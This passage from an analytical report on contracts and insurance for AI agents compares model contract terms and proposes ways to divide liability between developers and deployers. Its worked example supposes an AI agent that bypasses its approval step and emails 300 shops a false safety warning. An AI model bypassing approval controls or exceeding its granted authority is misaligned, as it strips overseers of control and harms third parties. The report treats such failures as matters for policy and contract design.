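Cyber insurance is a more recent and less flattering comparison. In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded that cyber insurers largely failed to improve their customers' security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. An insurer that demands an expensive audit can lose the customer to one that sends a short questionnaire.

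So far, some insurers have set requirements for AI cover. AIUC requires an audit, and Beazley asks about AI governance before insuring a business. But no published figures show that insured agents cause less harm than uninsured ones. According to Fortune (2025), AIUC also writes the audit standard, sells the insurance and has Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, as an early investor. The standard would be easier to trust if it were written by someone with less at stake.

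Insurers also have more influence over deployers than over developers. The retailer's insurer can insist on a payment limit but cannot make OpenAI retrain its model. OpenAI's own insurers have more leverage, though the company's cover for emerging AI risks is reportedly only up to $300 million. If deployers' insurers exclude failures at the developer, they will have no financial stake in preventing them.

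## What would an adapted contract look like?

Where insurers exclude failures at the developer, a deployer could still shift some of the loss to the developer through a different contract. Lawyers and officials have published several sets of template terms that a deployer could start from, but most deal more with data and copyright than with liability.

### Five sets of model terms

Common Paper's *AI Addendum* is a free add-on to the company's standard cloud and software contracts. Common Paper says a committee of more than 45 commercial lawyers wrote it, with feedback from founders and sales leaders. Lutz, Rubin and colleagues wrote their *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum* openly to favor buyers, in coordination with an American Bar Association task force, and Business Law Today published it in August 2024.

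*Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of Artificial Intelligence* (Naves, 2023) drafts terms for public bodies in the EU that buy AI. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) updates those terms, though the Commission stresses that it is a working document and not an official position.

The Society for Computers and Law's *Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023) prints supplier-friendly and customer-friendly wording side by side. Its eight contributors came from law firms, a bank and technology companies, among others. Another set of clauses, written for cloud services in general, is part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access* (2025), which builds on an expert group's report and aims mainly to help smaller businesses.

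| Model terms | Side favoured | Treatment of output | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Paper | Mostly the vendor | Customer owns it, vendor disclaims accuracy, copyright indemnity is optional | Only the underlying cloud agreement |
| Lutz and colleagues | Buyer | Must meet the buyer's requirements, be unbiased and cause no harm | None known |
| European Commission, AI for public bodies | Buyer | Buyer must be able to interpret it, but the required accuracy is left blank | None known |
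| Society for Computers and Law | One version for each side | Supplier either promises no explanation or must explain individual outputs on request | None known |
| European Commission, cloud services | Neither | Liability clauses have no separate rule for it | None known |

There is little evidence that these adapted terms are in use. The City of Irvine's *Cloud Service Agreement Order Form* (2025) applies Common Paper's cloud agreement to an AI assistant that records and summarises meetings, but it does not show that anyone uses the addendum. A contributor to *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, wrote that the public-sector clauses were becoming a source of good practice for private companies, but this is a claim about influence, not a count of users. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar*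 (2026) searched more than 670 publicly filed technology agreements signed since the start of 2023 and found that AI-specific terms were rare.

Common Paper's addendum would change little for the retailer. It leaves the main agreement's liability cap unchanged, and the six exceptions to its optional indemnity resemble OpenAI's and Anthropic's. It also bars customers from using AI for decisions in regulated fields without proper human oversight.

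At the opposite extreme, the addendum by Lutz and colleagues has the vendor warrant that its system will not cause any harm, including economic loss, and makes it liable even for "unpredictable behavior of the AI System's algorithms". The vendor's indemnity covers output that violates intellectual property "or other rights of any third party", which might include a manufacturer's right not to be defamed. But the addendum does not mention the cap in the main agreement, so a vendor could argue that the cap still applies. The addendum also requires the vendor to carry $5 million of cyber insurance per incident, though such a policy might not cover an agent's mistake.

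The public-sector clauses cover process well but have weak substantive requirements. Their annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to describe the required levels. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells calls the accuracy article "an empty shell" and expects less skilled public buyers to accept whatever their suppliers propose.

A deployer would therefore have to combine ideas from several sources. The most useful ones cover who pays, how much, what an agent may do, and what each side must record, report and let the other test.

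### Paying for what each side controlled

Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability* proposes dividing liability by who controlled the conduct that caused the loss. The vendor is responsible for meeting the specification and testing its work. The customer is responsible for its own data and instructions, later changes, and any agreed check it skipped. Each side then has a reason to prevent the mistakes it can prevent most cheaply.

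The proposal applies to vendors that use AI to produce agreed work, such as a market analysis. A developer selling general access to a model would object that it cannot price liability for uses it never sees. Morgan Lewis accepts that broad disclaimers are still common for standardised AI products. A deployer could partly answer the developer's objection by describing its intended use in the order form.

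Morgan Lewis would exclude a claim that results from the customer's inputs or from the customer's failure to carry out a safeguard. This rule is simple, but many failures have two causes. The $900 refund, for example, was paid because the date was ambiguous and the model misread it. Dividing such losses by percentage is fairer, but working out the percentages costs money. It would make sense to divide only losses above, say, $50,000 and to leave smaller ones with the deployer.

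### A higher cap for named harms

A developer that is 60% responsible for a large loss will still pay only a fraction of it if its liability is capped at twelve months' fees. The Commission's cloud clauses suggest three ways to limit liability for negligence, which the parties can combine: cover only direct damages, set a maximum such as a multiple of annual fees, or base the maximum on a risk assessment. Under the clauses, liability for intentional breaches and gross negligence is unlimited.

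In the risk assessment, each side estimates before signing what the other's negligence could cost it, including lost turnover, fines and third-party claims. A customer cannot recover losses above its estimate, but if the estimate is too high, the vendor may reject it or charge more. A cloud vendor thus learns how much each customer stands to lose. This works less well for AI, because few deployers could have predicted that one email would lead to a $2 million judgment. Setting the limit at a multiple of fees is cruder but easier to agree on.

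The contract should name the harms that qualify for the higher cap, such as outsiders' claims over an agent's unauthorised acts. It should also state that a judgment owed to an outsider is a direct loss. Otherwise the exclusion of consequential loss could defeat a claim for that loss, regardless of the cap.

Developers would object most to the risk of one fault affecting many deployers at once. If 1,000 deployers each had a cap of $1.2 million, one bad update could cost the developer $1.2 billion. The developer might agree to the higher cap only with an overall limit for each fault. If that limit were $100 million, 1,000 deployers with equal claims would get $100,000 each, so the higher cap would protect them much better against isolated failures than against widespread ones.

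### What the agent may do

Mayer Brown's *Contracting for Agentic AI Solutions* (2026) borrows from business process outsourcing, in which a company pays an outside firm to run a function such as payroll. The contract would contain a "delegation of authority" that lists what the agent may and may not do, and when it must ask a person. For example, an agent might be allowed to offer a customer a repair visit but not a refund. The vendor might warrant that the agent will stay within these limits and indemnify the deployer against third-party claims if the agent exceeds them.

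A contract could also limit an agent's authority. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that operate their users' online accounts, and defines a user's right to authorise such an agent as revocable and no wider than what the user may already do. Under a contract with that definition, a retailer could not expand its agent's authority by giving it a stolen password.

Writing the list takes time, and each approval slows the agent down. Mayer Brown also expects vendors to ask for exceptions where the customer configured the agent wrongly, supplied faulty data or approved the action. The exception for approved actions could let a vendor escape liability by making its agent ask for approval so often that the retailer's tired staff agreed to everything. The contract should therefore limit approval requests to a number that staff can properly consider.

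A developer would object that it sells a model and that the deployer decides which tools to connect. The objection is good when the deployer builds its own agent, and Mayer Brown aims its proposal at finished agents that the customer can hardly alter. For an agent the deployer builds, the developer could give a narrower warranty, for example that its own approval feature will hold an email until somebody clicks "send". Where a software firm builds the agent, that firm could give the remaining warranties. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) lists liability and governance among the points to settle with such a firm.

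### Keeping the records

Dividing liability by control does little good if nobody can prove who controlled what. Under the customer-friendly version of the Society for Computers and Law's clauses, if a supplier fails to keep the agreed records, the missing information is presumed to have proved the customer's point. The supplier can rebut this presumption, and the customer still has to prove causation and loss. The Commission's clauses for public bodies require suppliers to keep the logs they control for the length of the contract and hand them over at the end.

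Storing conversations costs money, and they can leak. Developers would also point out that many deployers demand zero data retention. Holding missing text against a developer that had agreed to delete it would be unfair. The contract could instead make one side responsible for keeping each record. The retailer would keep requests, tool logs and approvals, while the developer would keep the history of model versions and filter changes, which contains no customer data.

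The developer might still suspect the retailer of altering its logs, so the retailer could send the developer a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code computed from the log's contents. The developer could not read the log from the code, but if anyone changed the log later, it would no longer match the code.

### Warnings about incidents and model changes

The supplier-friendly clauses from the Society for Computers and Law require the customer to report problems and unexpected results. The customer-friendly version has no matching duty for the supplier, but a drafting note suggests considering whether the supplier should report defects and safety issues that other users have found. Deployers would benefit a lot from such reports, because a developer that hears about the same strange refund from a hundred shops can recognize a problem that a single shop might dismiss.

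A developer would worry that outsiders could use its fault notices as evidence and that fraudsters could learn from them. To limit what fraudsters learn, it could describe the fault and a temporary fix without revealing the exact wording that triggers the fault. A contract can prevent the deployer from treating a notice as an admission of liability, but it cannot bind outsiders. The parties also need a threshold for reporting, or deployers will get so many notices that they stop reading them.

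The supplier-friendly wording allows a supplier to update its AI system without telling the customer. The customer-friendly wording lets the parties agree that the supplier will keep earlier versions and return to one on request. A retailer whose refund agent got worse after an update could then go back to the old model while it tested the new one. Keeping old versions available takes up scarce computing capacity, so developers would want a time limit or an extra fee.

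The Commission's cloud clauses let a vendor change the contract without the customer's consent only if the change benefits the customer or new law requires it. The vendor must give 30 days' notice of a beneficial change, and it can never change the liability clause this way. It is hard to judge whether a model update is beneficial, since it may improve most answers but ruin the few a particular deployer relies on. A developer would also refuse to leave a dangerous flaw in place for 30 days. An exception for urgent fixes, with same-day notice, would solve this. Advance notice is feasible, since Google Cloud promises 30 days' notice before it brings any generally available feature under its extra safety terms.

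### The right to test

Under the Commission's clauses for public bodies, the supplier must test the system in the buyer's own environment if asked. The buyer may also audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification. The buyer pays for its auditor and for the supplier's reasonable costs, but owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. This gives the supplier a reason to fix any breach before the audit.

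Firms that build high-risk systems on someone else's model particularly need this, as Punzi and colleagues found, and Article 25 of the EU's AI Act will require a written agreement about the help they get. But a developer with 5,000 deployers cannot host 5,000 teams of auditors, and it would worry about exposing its trade secrets. One independent audit that all deployers can read would be cheaper. Each deployer could then test a new version on its own cases before switching, which would show it more about how the model handles its refunds than a visit to the developer's offices would.

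### The $2 million claim again

Suppose the retailer had such a contract when its agent emailed 300 shops a false safety warning and the zip manufacturer won a $2 million judgment. The contract specified that the agent would ask for approval before emailing anyone outside the company. It capped liability for outsiders' claims at five times annual fees, or $1.2 million, and treated the judgment as a direct loss.

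The developer's records show that the model bypassed the approval step, and the retailer's records show that the retailer had connected the agent to its full list of trade contacts, which the agent did not need for reading complaints. An independent expert assigns 60% of the cause to the model and 40% to the retailer. The developer pays $1.2 million, exactly the cap, and the retailer pays $800,000.

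| What happened | Developer pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Standard contract, retailer's best case without gross negligence | $240,000 | $1,760,000 |
| Records assign 60% of the cause to the model | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| Developer lost its records and is presumed fully responsible | $1,200,000 | $800,000 |
| Retailer lost its records and is presumed fully responsible | $0 | $2,000,000 |
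| Retailer exceeded the agreed scope and this caused the loss | $0 | $2,000,000 |

Losing the records costs the developer nothing extra here, because it has already reached its cap. If the records would have shown that the model caused only 20% of the damage, losing them would raise the developer's bill from $400,000 to $1.2 million. The presumption therefore penalizes the loss of records only when the developer has a fairly good case. A developer with a bad case might prefer to lose the evidence, so the contract should remove the cap if the developer deliberately deletes records.

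These presumptions are also harsher than the one from the Society for Computers and Law. Under the Society's wording, missing records might establish that the model bypassed the approval step, but the retailer would recover nothing unless it also proved that the bypass caused the manufacturer's loss.

In the last row, the contract let the agent read complaints but not send email, and the retailer connected it to email anyway. It is reasonable for the retailer to pay, because the developer had agreed to a much safer use. The exclusion should apply only if exceeding the scope contributed to the loss. For example, a retailer that also used the agent to translate canteen menus should keep its cover for losses that the translation did not contribute to.

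The same percentages have to apply if the manufacturer sues the developer. The retailer would then reimburse the developer for $800,000 of the judgment, whereas OpenAI's May 2025 terms would require it to pay the full $2 million plus legal costs. Keeping the uncapped indemnity would cancel the new division of liability whenever an outsider sued the developer.

The new terms would also give the developer a stronger incentive to fix its model. In the earlier example, one weakness led to ten such judgments a year, and the developer could remove it for $3 million. The developer would now owe $12 million a year if it left the weakness in place, so the repair would pay for itself within months. Each retailer would still have $800,000 at stake, so it would still have a good reason to restrict its agent's contacts.

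### Would developers agree?

Most deployers could not get these terms today. Clifford Chance thinks higher caps and audit rights may be negotiable in large or bespoke deals, but perhaps not for off-the-shelf tools. Lutz and colleagues also wrote their addendum for enterprise deals or other substantial purchases. Clifford Chance expects suppliers to offer more as adoption grows, as they did with cloud software.

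The new terms would help a small deployer less, even if it could get them. If a shop pays $24,000 a year, the developer's liability would be capped at $120,000, leaving the shop to pay $1.88 million of the same judgment. A minimum cap of, say, $1 million for outsiders' claims would protect the shop better, but the developer might then lose money on small customers.

Official model terms may help businesses that cannot negotiate. The European Commission wants courts to consider its cloud clauses when they decide whether a data-related term is unfair under the Data Act, so the clauses could matter even to companies that never sign them. According to the Commission's *Innovative technologies and data in contracts*, an expert group began work in July 2026 on model terms for "AI contracting". The project mainly concerns using AI to make and perform contracts, so it may clarify who is bound when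 an AI agent buys something, but not who pays for a false accusation.

Developers would probably raise their prices. If one deployer in 1,000 had a $1.2 million claim each year, the expected cost would be $1,200 per deployer, or 0.5% of the retailer's annual bill. At one in 100, it would be $12,000, or 5%. The real increase would be larger because the developer would also have to hold money in reserve for shared faults. A deployer that uses a model only to summarise meetings should not have to pay for the higher cap, so developers could sell it as an option.

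Developers might also prohibit risky uses, such as having agents email outsiders. That would sometimes be the right result, since a developer that won't accept any liability for a use at any price may know something its customers don't. But some deployers would respond by running an open model themselves. They would then have no developer to share the loss with, and outsiders would be no safer.

The hardest objection is that two businesses can divide their liability perfectly and still have little reason to protect anyone else. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 500 applicants, who each lose $4,000, for a total of $2 million. Most of them never learn why they were rejected. If only five sue and win, the employer and the developer owe $20,000 between them. A $100,000 repair would cost the two companies more than it saves them, however they split the bill.

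The Commission's clauses for public bodies would do the most to help applicants discover that they have a claim. An optional clause requires the supplier to help explain decisions to the people affected, and the buyer may publish the conclusions of its audits. But two private companies have little reason to add such clauses, because every applicant who learns of a mistake could cost them money.
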